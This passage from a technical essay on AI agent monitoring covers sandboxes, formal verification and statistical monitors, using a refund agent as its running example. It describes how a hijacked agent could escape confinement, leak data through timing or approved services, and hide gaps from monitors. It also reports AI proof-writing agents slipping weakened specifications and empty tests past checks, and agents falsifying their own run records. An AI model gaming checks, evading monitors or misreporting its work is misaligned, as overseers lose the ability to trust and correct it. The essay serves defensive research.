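4. If the request needs a password or key, the Airlock machine replaces the agent's placeholder with the real one.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and may also control the host. Even then, file and network requests have to pass the policy, provided that Airlock's trusted computing base works correctly. That base consists of the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine, including a Linux kernel. The design adds about 12,600 lines of code, some of them outside the base. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that Airlock is secure by analysing its design, and their experiments measured speed.

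The record is complete only at a certain level of detail. It lists every file the agent creates, renames or deletes, but combines all reads and writes of an open file into one entry. It leaves out incoming network traffic and whatever the agent computes inside its own machine. For the refund agent, it would show a connection to the payment service, but a connection alone isn't a *req*. To get that event, the operator would have to run the refund tool in the Airlock machine or take it from the payment service.

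In Airlock, the scaffold runs inside the machine that the designers expect an attacker to take over. The agent could therefore rewrite the scaffold code that an engineer used to draw the automaton, so the refund tool's lock also has to move outside that machine.

An attacker who takes over the Airlock machine itself can add false records but can't change earlier ones without detection. Each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the one before it, and the outside ledger holds a hash of each batch along with as many of its records as fit. The ledger receives records of files, unencrypted web requests and name lookups in batches, every two seconds by default, so the last few seconds of these may be lost. Records of new encrypted connections are already in the ledger, because each connection waits until its record is there.

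This protects the monitor's evidence about the past. If an *auth* entered the ledger before the takeover and no *req* came before that *auth*, R1 is satisfied whatever happens next. An earlier verdict of "satisfied" on R2 can still turn out to be wrong, even if every record behind it is intact, because an attacker, like an agent that replans, might request another refund that never settles.

The sandbox does not block every route out of the machine. An agent could pass a message to a malicious host by varying the timing of its requests. The guarantees also don't cover physical attacks or the misuse of services that the policy permits, so an agent could still send customer data to an approved address.

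No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a small development board that emulates them. Twelve agent tasks, each run six times with GPT-6.1 Sol, took an average of 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it. Adding the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because a task opened about 15 encrypted connections and each waited about a quarter of a second. The slowdown looks small partly because the model's response time made up over 70% of the total. Local work alone took 33% longer, and the channel between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection inside one machine.

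*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a similar separation for ordinary processors. The agent runs in a microVM without a network card, and a program on the host decides what may pass each exit and signs it. If the system can't store a required record, it stops the microVM, so a lost event ends the run instead of leaving a silent gap. A refund may still be open when that happens. The operator has to trust the host, which Airlock treats as a possible attacker. On most encrypted connections, the record contains the address but not the content, so it can't settle R3. Ghosh tested the code with random malformed inputs and fixed the nine faults this revealed, but a first version of any such system probably contains more.

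### How many users run a sandbox

These designs help only operators who use them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so the share among all users is probably lower. However, 7 of the 35 who had never used a separate sandbox considered the one built into their coding agent sufficient, and counting them would raise the share to 49%.

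Of the 35 people without a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among current and former users, the most common complaints were about network access and having to set up tools and logins again, with 8 mentions each out of 33.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, to remove these obstacles. It gives the agent the user's current folder, copies over the agent's settings and keeps the login details outside the microVM. A switch can block all network traffic except calls to the model. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, as many as Docker's commercial sandbox, while three other products passed 12. The tests, which Prasakis ran alone, checked only whether a feature existed.

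SideKernel would give a monitor very little information, because it doesn't yet log what the agent does with files and processes or which outside addresses it contacts. The monitor would have no record in which to look for *exit* or any other event. SideKernel may confine the agent well, although nobody has formally reviewed the security of its code. The agent can still change or delete anything in the shared folder, as it could without a sandbox.

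### What a designer may still assume

None of these sandboxes comes with a proof that the agent can't escape. A cautious designer might want to allow for an escape that nobody notices. If A is the set of traces that the sandbox permits, the new assumption would have to contain every trace that starts like one in A and then continues in any way at all:

A_esc = {uσ : u ∈ Pref(A), σ ∈ Σ^ω}.

The empty trace is a prefix of every trace in A, so u can be empty. A_esc is then Σ^ω, which rules out no behaviour. The designer therefore has to assume that the sandbox holds, and should state that condition in the verdict, as in "R3 satisfied, provided that the processor, its firmware and the Airlock machine work correctly".

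Whether it is reasonable to assume that the sandbox contains the agent depends on the model, unlike the soundness of an automaton extracted from the scaffold's code. A sandbox with an undiscovered fault may contain one model for years and fail to contain the next, even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed. A mathematical proof that the isolation code is correct could remove this dependence for whatever the proof covers.

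Without such a proof, the designer can make fewer verdicts depend on confinement. R1 and R2 concern refunds, and every refund must go through the payment service. Suppose the service accepts requests only with a key that the agent never holds, and keeps its own log of requests and settlements. Then *req* and *done* appear in that log however the agent sent the request. If the identity check also runs and logs outside the sandbox, an escaped agent can falsify the verdicts only by breaking into one of these services or their logs. The monitor still needs completeness and integrity, but only from a few services with narrow tasks.

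R3 has no such place to watch, because a leak can go anywhere. The operator can instead reduce what there is to leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Keeping data out of the sandbox limits the damage. Airlock keeps credentials out, so an agent that finds a way around the Airlock machine still has only placeholders. The refund agent could likewise hold an order number instead of the customer's name and address, and leave those details to ordinary code outside the sandbox, as with the send_confirmation tool described earlier. An escaped agent could then reveal the details only if it got them from another system or the customer had typed them into the conversation.

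## What can be assumed from formally verified components around the agent?

A formally verified component comes with a mathematical proof that its code, or a model of it, meets a specification. In the refund agent, the refund tool, its lock and the code that checks permissions could all be verified. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs the tester tried, a proof covers every input, including those a hijacked model would choose. But R1, R2 and R3 concern the whole system, in which an unverified neural network decides what to do next.

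### Splitting the proof at the model's output

Assume-guarantee reasoning handles such systems by splitting the proof. Let M₁ be the conventional part of the system, M₂ the learned part and P the requirement. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. The simplest rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

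Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together, and "true" is the assumption that excludes nothing. An engineer proves that the conventional part meets the requirement if the learned part stays within A, and must then ensure separately that the learned part does stay within A.

If the refund tool checks the login itself, ⟨true, M₁, R1⟩ holds and the engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the model. If the tool paid every request instead, R1 would hold only if the model never requested a refund too early, which nobody can prove.

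Often nobody writes down the assumption A. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled machines, found that explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare, even for guarantees whose implementations commonly use them. Most of the analyses treated the network as an ordinary model, such as a smooth function.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

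In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed A automatically for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it points. A conventional controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

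In the coarsest version, the plane can be left of centre, centred or right of centre, and can point left, straight or right. This gives nine possible estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that the plane stays within its limits if every estimate is correct. They then allowed the network to output anything and computed which sequences of estimates are safe:

1. Combine the controller and the model of the plane's movement with an automaton that enters an error state when the plane breaks a limit. Hide all events except the estimates.
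2. Mark as an error every state from which the plane can break a limit before the network's next estimate.
3. Merge all the states that the same sequence of estimates can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error too, because that sequence doesn't guarantee safety.
4. If the conventional part can never accept some estimate in some state, add a transition from there to a new state in which the network may do anything.
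5. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining automaton is called the weakest assumption, A_w, because it forbids no more than necessary. If the monitor can observe the plane's real position as well as the estimates, a network satisfies A_w exactly when the whole system satisfies P. If it can observe only the estimates, A_w can be stricter, and for some systems A_w permits nothing.

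Suppose the plane is centred and straight, but the network estimates that it points left. The controller turns right, and the plane ends up right of centre and pointing right. A_w allows this mistake. Now only a left turn keeps the plane on the taxiway, and only three of the nine possible estimates produce one. If the network's next estimate is "centred and straight", the controller goes straight and the plane leaves the taxiway. Step 2 therefore marks the state immediately after that estimate as an error.

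The assumptions are small. In the coarsest version, A_w has 7 states and the conventional part has 99. In the finest version, which has 303 possible estimates, A_w has 301 states and the conventional part has 92,709. The computation for the finest version took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The 7 states correspond to the 7 positions the plane can reach. In the model, a position and a command determine the next position, so the monitor can work out where the plane is from its starting point and the estimates so far. It needs no second sensor, but it depends on an exact model of the plane's movement. A gust of wind could push the real plane to a position the monitor doesn't expect.

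Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often a real network would violate A_w by measuring TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and putting the error rates into a probabilistic model. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of a violation tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

The error rates printed in the paper show how quickly this can happen. When the plane is centred and straight, the network's estimate makes it turn right with a probability of 29%. The next estimate then fails to turn it back with a probability of 26%. Together with the rarer mistake in the other direction, this means that about 8% of runs violate A_w within the first two images. (The calculation treats errors in distance and direction as independent, as the paper's model does.)

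A violation of A_w need not cause an accident, because the monitor can stop the plane or hand control to the pilot before the plane breaks a limit. But Păsăreanu acknowledges in the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that such a monitor is safe but stops the system from operating.

### An assumption that the monitor has to check

Henzinger and Saraç use "assumption" to mean a description of what the system can do, which the monitor relies on to reach a verdict. Here, the assumption A_w describes what the network would have to do for the system to be safe. The algorithm computes A_w without any information about the network, so the computation gives no reason to think the network satisfies it. In the talk, Păsăreanu describes formally proving that it does as "difficult (impossible?)" and proposes checking A_w at runtime instead.

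The monitor checks A_w, so it can stop the plane in time. If it assumed A_w instead, it would report the requirement as satisfied before the plane moved, which would be circular. With this check, the network, the monitor and the emergency stop together satisfy P, provided that the model of the plane is accurate and stopping is safe. This statement about the combined system is the one another monitor can soundly assume.

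Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such contracts can't quantify how safe the system is once the network breaks them. They return to measured error rates but keep a separate set for each environment condition. TaxiNet estimated the plane's direction correctly in 91.25% of bright images and only 53.87% of dark ones, so a violation probability measured in daylight is a poor guide to the probability at dusk.

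Păsăreanu's talk ended with the open question of what assumptions might look like for language models. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues applied assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the agent must guarantee that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor checks both the assumption and the guarantee on the trace, so it can tell a failure of the agent from a failure of its surroundings.

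Wang and colleagues' proofs about their workflows assume that each model step performs its task correctly. Formal or external tools can check 1,302 of the workflows' 1,460 conditions after a run, while the other 158 depend on a language model's judgement.

The weakest-assumption algorithm itself would add little for R1. If the refund tool has no check of its own, the weakest assumption on the sequence of events is that no refund request comes before authentication, which is R1 again. The algorithm helps when several steps lie between the model's output and the harm, as when an aircraft drifts towards the edge of a taxiway.

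### Wrappers that replace unsafe actions

A wrapper can temporarily override the learned part instead of stopping the system. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, pairs an untrusted, high-performance controller with a simple, verified one. A switch checks whether the verified controller could still recover after the next step. If not, the verified controller takes over.

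A shield chooses the replacement action, or the list of permitted actions, one step at a time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute shields automatically for agents that learn by trial and error. One example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Its inlet valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed.

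The algorithm treats safety as a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the agent chooses the next action. It computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. In state g, after observation l, the shield permits exactly the actions a that lead to a next state δ(g, l, a) in W. At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. AGENT-C is less strict because it allows a call if at least one continuation would comply, even if the environment could prevent that continuation.

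For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield doesn't need to know how much energy the heater uses, which is what the agent is trying to learn. It does need an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that includes everything the real tank can do to the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the requirement can fail only if the environment has left this abstraction. In the notation used for R1, the combined system satisfies

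¬violation W mismatch,

where W is the "weak until" operator, *violation* means that the requirement has failed and *mismatch* that the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. If the inlet delivers 3 litres per second, the shield's guarantee ends. In the tank's game, every state after a mismatch counts as won, so from then on the shield permits every action.

For continuous movement, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* by Fulton and Platzer starts from a machine-checked proof about a controller and the differential equations that describe its surroundings. A tool called ModelPlex turns the proof into two runtime checks. The controller monitor tests whether the proof allows the next action. The model monitor tests whether the equations can explain the change between the states before and after an action.

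Fulton and Platzer's method, justified speculative control, lets the agent choose freely among the allowed actions as long as the model monitor finds no mismatch. After a mismatch, the agent may take any action, on the grounds that the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is safe if the model is accurate. The agent must be able to observe the full state.

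They tested this on a simulated car that follows another. After 1,000 training steps without the monitors, the learned policy crashed from 10,644 of 12,848 starting states. With the monitors it never crashed, but it lost the car in front from 12,559 of them and followed it steadily from only 289. When they shifted the car's position by two units in 5% of steps, which the model didn't allow for, the monitored car crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training.

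The wrappers differ in what a monitor may assume about the combined system:

| Wrapper | Assumption about the combined system | Model of the environment it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for A_w with an emergency stop | The plane never breaks its limits | The plane's exact response to each command, its starting position and a safe way to stop |
| Simplex | The system never leaves the region from which the verified controller can recover | The system's dynamics, with bounds on disturbances and on the time the switch takes |
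| Shield | No violation occurs before the environment leaves the abstraction | A finite automaton that includes every relevant behaviour of the environment |
| Justified speculative control | Every state is safe as long as each observed step fits the model | Differential equations, a proof about them and full observation of the state |

All of these wrappers require a model of the world in which the policy acts, but not of the policy itself. That model is much easier to write for a water tank than for the websites and customers that a software agent deals with.

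### A proof for every tool call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, reduce this problem by modelling only the tools. In their October 2026 design, the agent has to attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call. A gate checks the proof before the call runs. (Ciliberto and colleagues call the gate the Airlock, but it has nothing to do with the sandbox of that name.)

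In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment: the agent commits at most €2,000, the passport goes only to the consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A call then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent writes the call and a proof in the language Lean.
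2. The gate works out for itself which statement the agent has to prove. It derives this from the contract, from models of what the tools can do and from the information available to the agent.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the gate makes the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason.

Suppose the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The statement it would have to prove is false, so no proof can succeed. The same is true if an email persuades the agent to send the passport to a stranger. The gate doesn't have to detect the commission or the planted instruction.

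Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the run for every agent, including a malicious one. The operator still has to trust the proof checker, the gate's other software and the models of the tools. If a booking tool adds a fee that its model leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even though its proofs are correct. Some clauses also depend on a learned component. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the contract treats its rating as the truth, so the proof guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, even if the hotel is bad.

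The usual alternative is a policy engine, a program that decides by itself whether to allow a call. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that such an engine can enforce only rules that it can decide at the time of the call. With their gate, the agent must find the proof, so a clause can be any precise statement. The agent can divide the €2,000 among bookings in any way, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within the budget. However, a harmless call fails if the agent can't find its proof.

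The developers of Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy engine, wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved, for instance, that it denies every request that no policy permits, and that a policy forbidding a request overrides any policy permitting it. Customers run separate Rust code, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), work on the proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing helped find 21 more.

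For the refund agent, a Cedar policy could permit a refund only if the request is marked "authenticated". The proofs cover the engine's decision, but not whether the policy expresses what the operator wants or whether the mark is true. Cedar decides each request from the data it receives and keeps no history, so the application must record who has logged in. The operator can assume R1 only if the code that does this is also correct and every refund request passes through the engine.

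### What a proof leaves uncovered

Each of these guarantees depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a proof about code, it usually includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and any unverified code that passes data in or out.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, found by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. They were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

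The study shows where to look for faults in a verified refund tool. The proof might correctly show that the tool pays only if the login record is valid, while an unverified database library gives the tool yesterday's record. Monitors have the same weakness. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the events the monitor reads.

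AI systems now write many proofs, which adds the risk that they change what they have to prove. Suppose an AI system can't prove that the refund tool pays only authenticated customers. If it is allowed to edit the definition of "authenticated", it can make everybody qualify. The proof then succeeds, but the tool can pay anyone.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a development process designed around this risk. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of proofs and definitions for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. The programs they built check the answers of automated solvers, which other verification tools rely on. A human reviewed only the specifications, not the proofs or the code. After that review, the system blocked the implementing agents from editing the specifications.

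Philipp then planted defects to test the safeguards. The verified checker rejected all five false proofs, but the tools around it let through two of three edits to a protected specification, two of four hidden commands that make a verifier skip a proof, all seven tests that tested nothing, and all three changes to the trusted code that prints the result. After repairs, Philipp reran the same defects and none got through, but new variants still might.

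Some of the mistakes had not been planted. The definition of one translation step failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validator reported complete success each time. Deliberate changes to the checkers' code exposed a gap that was also unplanted. With two exit commands swapped, a checker still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because its own correctness proof didn't cover the lines that print the answer. A runtime monitor with the same fault would report violations as successes.

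Philipp acknowledges that protecting a specification doesn't make it correct. A wrong specification can pass review and stay protected. The fast checkers ran about eight times faster on 29 test proofs than a checker whose guarantee extends to its machine code, but they rely on the ordinary Rust compiler. The process doesn't address attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

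Proof-carrying contracts avoid one of these problems, because the gate forms each statement itself and the agent can't weaken it. But someone, possibly another AI system, still has to write the contract and the models of the tools, and these need the same review and protection.

### What R1, R2 and R3 gain

Formal verification is most useful for R1, because the refund tool can enforce R1 without relying on the model or the payment service. An engineer can prove that the tool sends a refund only for an order whose owner has passed the identity check. The monitor may then assume R1 from the start. The proof remains valid when the operator changes the model, but not when a programmer changes the tool or adds another route to the payment service.

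For R2, a proof is most useful for the lock and the timeout in the scaffold. The lock had a subtle fault if a second request arrived while a payout was under way. An engineer reading the code may overlook this, but an attempt to prove that no settlement follows a lock would fail on that order of events, as long as the model of the code includes it. If the lock is verified, the monitor can trust its "violated" verdict after two requests. A gate that only refuses the second request leaves R2 undecidable, even if the gate is verified.

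A proof about the agent's side cannot guarantee that the payment service will pay. Shields handle only safety requirements, so a shield can be applied only to the version of R2 with a deadline. If the abstraction allows the payment service to fail, the service can cause a violation after any request, and the shield has to forbid all refunds. If the abstraction states that the service always pays in time, the shield permits refunds, but the deadline is then met only by assumption. A proof-carrying contract could have the settlement of one refund as its goal. The agent can prove the goal once the money has arrived, which shows that R2 is met for that refund, but if the money never arrives, the contract only expires.

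The most relevant proof for R3 concerns information flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an interpreter for agent programs, with theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean. The central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that data labelled confidential can't influence what somebody without access to that label observes. Because language models are random, the theorem compares output probabilities instead of single outputs. It holds for every agent written in the calculus, so the operator doesn't have to prove anything about the model.

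If the operator labels addresses and order histories as confidential, the monitor can assume that no message to an outsider depends on them. The calculus also lets a program deliberately relabel data, but it keeps trustworthiness and confidentiality labels separate, so an operator can let the agent act on the contents of an untrusted email without weakening the protection of customer data. The theorem doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether a run finishes. It also doesn't cover data that arrives with the wrong label, or data that a tool sends out without the interpreter detecting it.

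## What can be assumed from statistics of the agent's past runs?

The sources covered so far leave the policy free to choose any action that the surrounding software permits. Records of past runs are the only source that shows which actions the policy tends to choose. If the refund agent has served 1,000 customers without requesting a refund before authentication, the operator has evidence that such requests are rare, which no list of tools or proof about the scaffold could provide. The records don't show that such a request is impossible, so a monitor has to use them differently from the other sources.

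### A probability distribution instead of a set

An assumption in the earlier sense is a set A, and each trace either belongs to it or doesn't. A statistical model is a probability distribution P over traces. After the finite trace u, the monitor can compute how likely the run is to satisfy the requirement φ:

P(φ | u) = P(the run begins with u and satisfies φ) / P(the run begins with u).

The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the run's probability of success falls below it. Later events can raise the probability again, so an alarm isn't final, unlike the verdict "violated". A single run also can't refute the model. If the monitor gives a run a 99% chance of success and the run fails, it may be the one failure expected in a hundred such runs.

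The operator could turn P back into a set by keeping every trace with a positive probability. If the model gives unseen behaviour a probability of zero, this set leaves out rare behaviour and is probably unsound. If the model gives everything a positive probability, the set excludes nothing. The operator needs knowledge from another source, such as the dispatcher's code, to decide which traces should have a probability of zero.

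Endless runs cause a further problem. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent breaks a rule with probability at least p > 0. The probability that it keeps the rule for n steps is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Even if p is one in a billion, the monitor would report from the start that the agent has probability 0 of keeping the rule forever. By the same reasoning, if an open refund always has a probability of at least p of settling at the next step, then R2, which requires every refund to settle, holds with probability 1. The monitor would also report this before the first event, and the result would depend entirely on the assumption that no refund is ever stuck for good. Statistical monitors are therefore more useful for runs that end, or for a fixed number of steps.

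### How ProbGuard learns a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, introduced a monitor that learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run got there. The version of August 2026 explains the method with a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on:

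1. An expert defines the unsafe situation: the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen and the time limit has passed.
2. Each of these conditions becomes a predicate, a statement that is true or false at any moment. The truth values of all three form the abstract state, so there are at most 2³ = 8 states. The expert removes impossible states and transitions.
3. The operator records runs, translates them into sequences of abstract states and counts the transitions.
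4. A formula turns the counts into probabilities.
5. During a new run, the monitor finds the current abstract state and the probability P_safe that the chain never reaches an unsafe state from there. If P_safe is below the threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

For step 4, let n_ij be the number of recorded transitions from state i to state j, n_i the number of all transitions out of i, and k_i the number of transitions out of i that the expert considers possible. The estimate is

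P̂(j | i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i α) if the transition is possible, and 0 otherwise.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set α to 1, which amounts to adding one imaginary occurrence of every possible transition. This is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a possible transition missing from the record would get a probability of zero.

ProbGuard can intervene by halting the agent or by re-prompting it. To re-prompt, it adds a message to the prompt stating the rule, the current state and the evidence for the risk. In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. P_safe is 0.86, below the θ of 0.9, so the monitor adds the message, and the agent turns off the stove before leaving. The model could ignore the message, because re-prompting doesn't block actions.

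The chain stays fixed during a run, so ProbGuard can compute P_safe for every state in advance. With 32 states, this reduces the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50. The monitor is then essentially a table with one P_safe value per abstract state.

### A chain for R1, worked by hand

R1 forbids refund requests before authentication. Suppose the refund tool doesn't check this itself, and the operator has recorded 30 runs. In 18 of them, the customer logged in before the agent opened an order. In the other 12, the agent opened an order first. Of these 12 customers, 11 then logged in, but in one run the agent requested a refund without a login. A run can also stay in the same state for a step, for instance while the agent asks a question. Each cell shows the recorded count and then the smoothed probability:

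| From | Same state | Order open, no login | Logged in | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 → 11/44 | 12 → 13/44 | 18 → 19/44 | 0 → 1/44 |
| Order open, no login | 3 → 4/18 | – | 11 → 12/18 | 1 → 2/18 |

Once the customer has logged in, R1 can't fail, so P_safe is 1. After a violation it is 0. Let x be P_safe when an order is open without a login, and y be P_safe at the start. Then

x = (4/18)x + 12/18, so x = 12/14 ≈ 0.857;

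y = (11/44)y + (13/44)x + 19/44, so y = (13x + 19)/33 ≈ 0.913.

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises no alarm at the start, but raises one when the agent opens an order without a login. At that point, the agent can still ask the customer to log in.

Without smoothing, x would be 11/12 ≈ 0.917 and y would be 29/30 ≈ 0.967, so the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm in either state. The alarm therefore depends on α. The unsmoothed y is the share of clean runs, so at the start of a run the chain adds nothing to a simple count. The chain is useful because it gives separate estimates for states in the middle of a run.

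If the one bad run had gone well, the unsmoothed chain would give R1 a probability of exactly 1. The smoothed chain would still predict a violation in 5.8% of runs, entirely because of the imaginary occurrences.

### Household tasks and simulated driving

In the household experiment, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and carried out tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task to learn the chains, then compared several settings:

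| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompting, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halting, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halting, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halting, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but also 82% of the completions. Re-prompting was a better compromise, completing almost as many tasks as halting at θ = 0.3 with half as many unsafe runs. But if the operator needs a certain number of tasks done and can start new runs until they are, the strictest halting leads to slightly fewer unsafe runs than re-prompting. At these rates, 100 completed tasks come with about 68 unsafe runs without a monitor, 29 with re-prompting and 25 with the strictest halting.

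In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite as evidence for runtime monitoring the finding that re-prompting reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% compared with no monitor. They also give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because those seven each rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

The second experiment used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The researchers learned a chain from 30 runs in each of seven scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. They measured how long before the event the monitor raised an alarm, and how often it raised one in separate runs that stayed safe:

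| θ | Average warning time, by scenario | Median scenario | Scenarios under 1 second | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01–15.84 s | 6.22 s | 3 of 7 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01–23.02 s | 9.33 s | 2 of 7 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77–38.66 s | 15.84 s | 1 of 7 | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the monitor raises no alarm until the predicted risk of a violation exceeds 70%. This avoids false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to compute its answer. At θ = 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm in every safe run, so its long warning times are little evidence that it can predict violations.

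### How many runs the estimates need

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe the accuracy of a chain with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ is the learned one, the bound has the form

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the risk that the recorded runs are unrepresentative by chance. The researchers choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the estimate should be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

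A sample of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs is always enough to estimate a single probability this well. Here that is 185 runs, the lower end of the researchers' range for driving (185 to 1,016). Their range for the household chains is higher, 530 to 100,000, because that bound covers many requirements at once and allows for unseen transitions. The experiments used 30 runs per chain. The researchers acknowledge this and present the results as a test of usefulness, not as certification.

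With 30 runs, the same formula gives an error of up to 25 percentage points, so if the reported probability is 70%, the true probability could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. There is even less data on states in the middle of a run. In the refund example, only 12 runs reached the state that triggers the alarm, so the error there could be up to 39 points.

Accurate estimates are even harder to get for states that the agent rarely leaves. Suppose that at each step a car collides with probability 0.0005, reaches safety with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays in the same state. Its true risk of collision is 50%. If the learned probabilities are 0.0002 for collision and 0.0008 for safety, each is wrong by only 0.0003, but the predicted risk is 20%. In the driving chains, the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For these chains, the bound that allows for unseen transitions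 would need an impractical number of runs, so the researchers dropped smoothing, and unseen transitions again count as impossible.

An error of 10 points is in any case too coarse for rare violations. If all recorded runs were clean, the operator can use a simpler calculation. With a violation rate of p, the probability of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining rate is

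p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean runs | Highest remaining violation rate | Violations in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 185 | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 1,016 | 0.29% | about 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

Even 1,016 clean runs are compatible with about 30 violations in the next 10,000. Lowering the upper limit on the violation rate to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The limit never reaches zero, so no number of clean runs justifies assuming that a violation can't happen.

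The runs also have to be independent. In the household experiment, GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token each time, so 30 attempts at the same task may be nearly identical and contain less information than 30 varied ones.

Finally, the operator can count only the violations they recognise. The trace doesn't record leaks, so a run that broke R3 may look clean. If the operator's checks find only half of all leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.59% after 1,016 apparently clean runs. The count is even less reliable if the agent can falsify its own record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

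### Learning while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model during deployment instead of fixing it in advance. It learns a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of a tool from the tool's uncertain outcome. AgentGuard updates the transition counts after each tool call, and a model checker regularly recomputes quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success. In an example with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, AgentGuard could also estimate how many more steps a repair will take. A very high estimate suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, so the operator can end the run.

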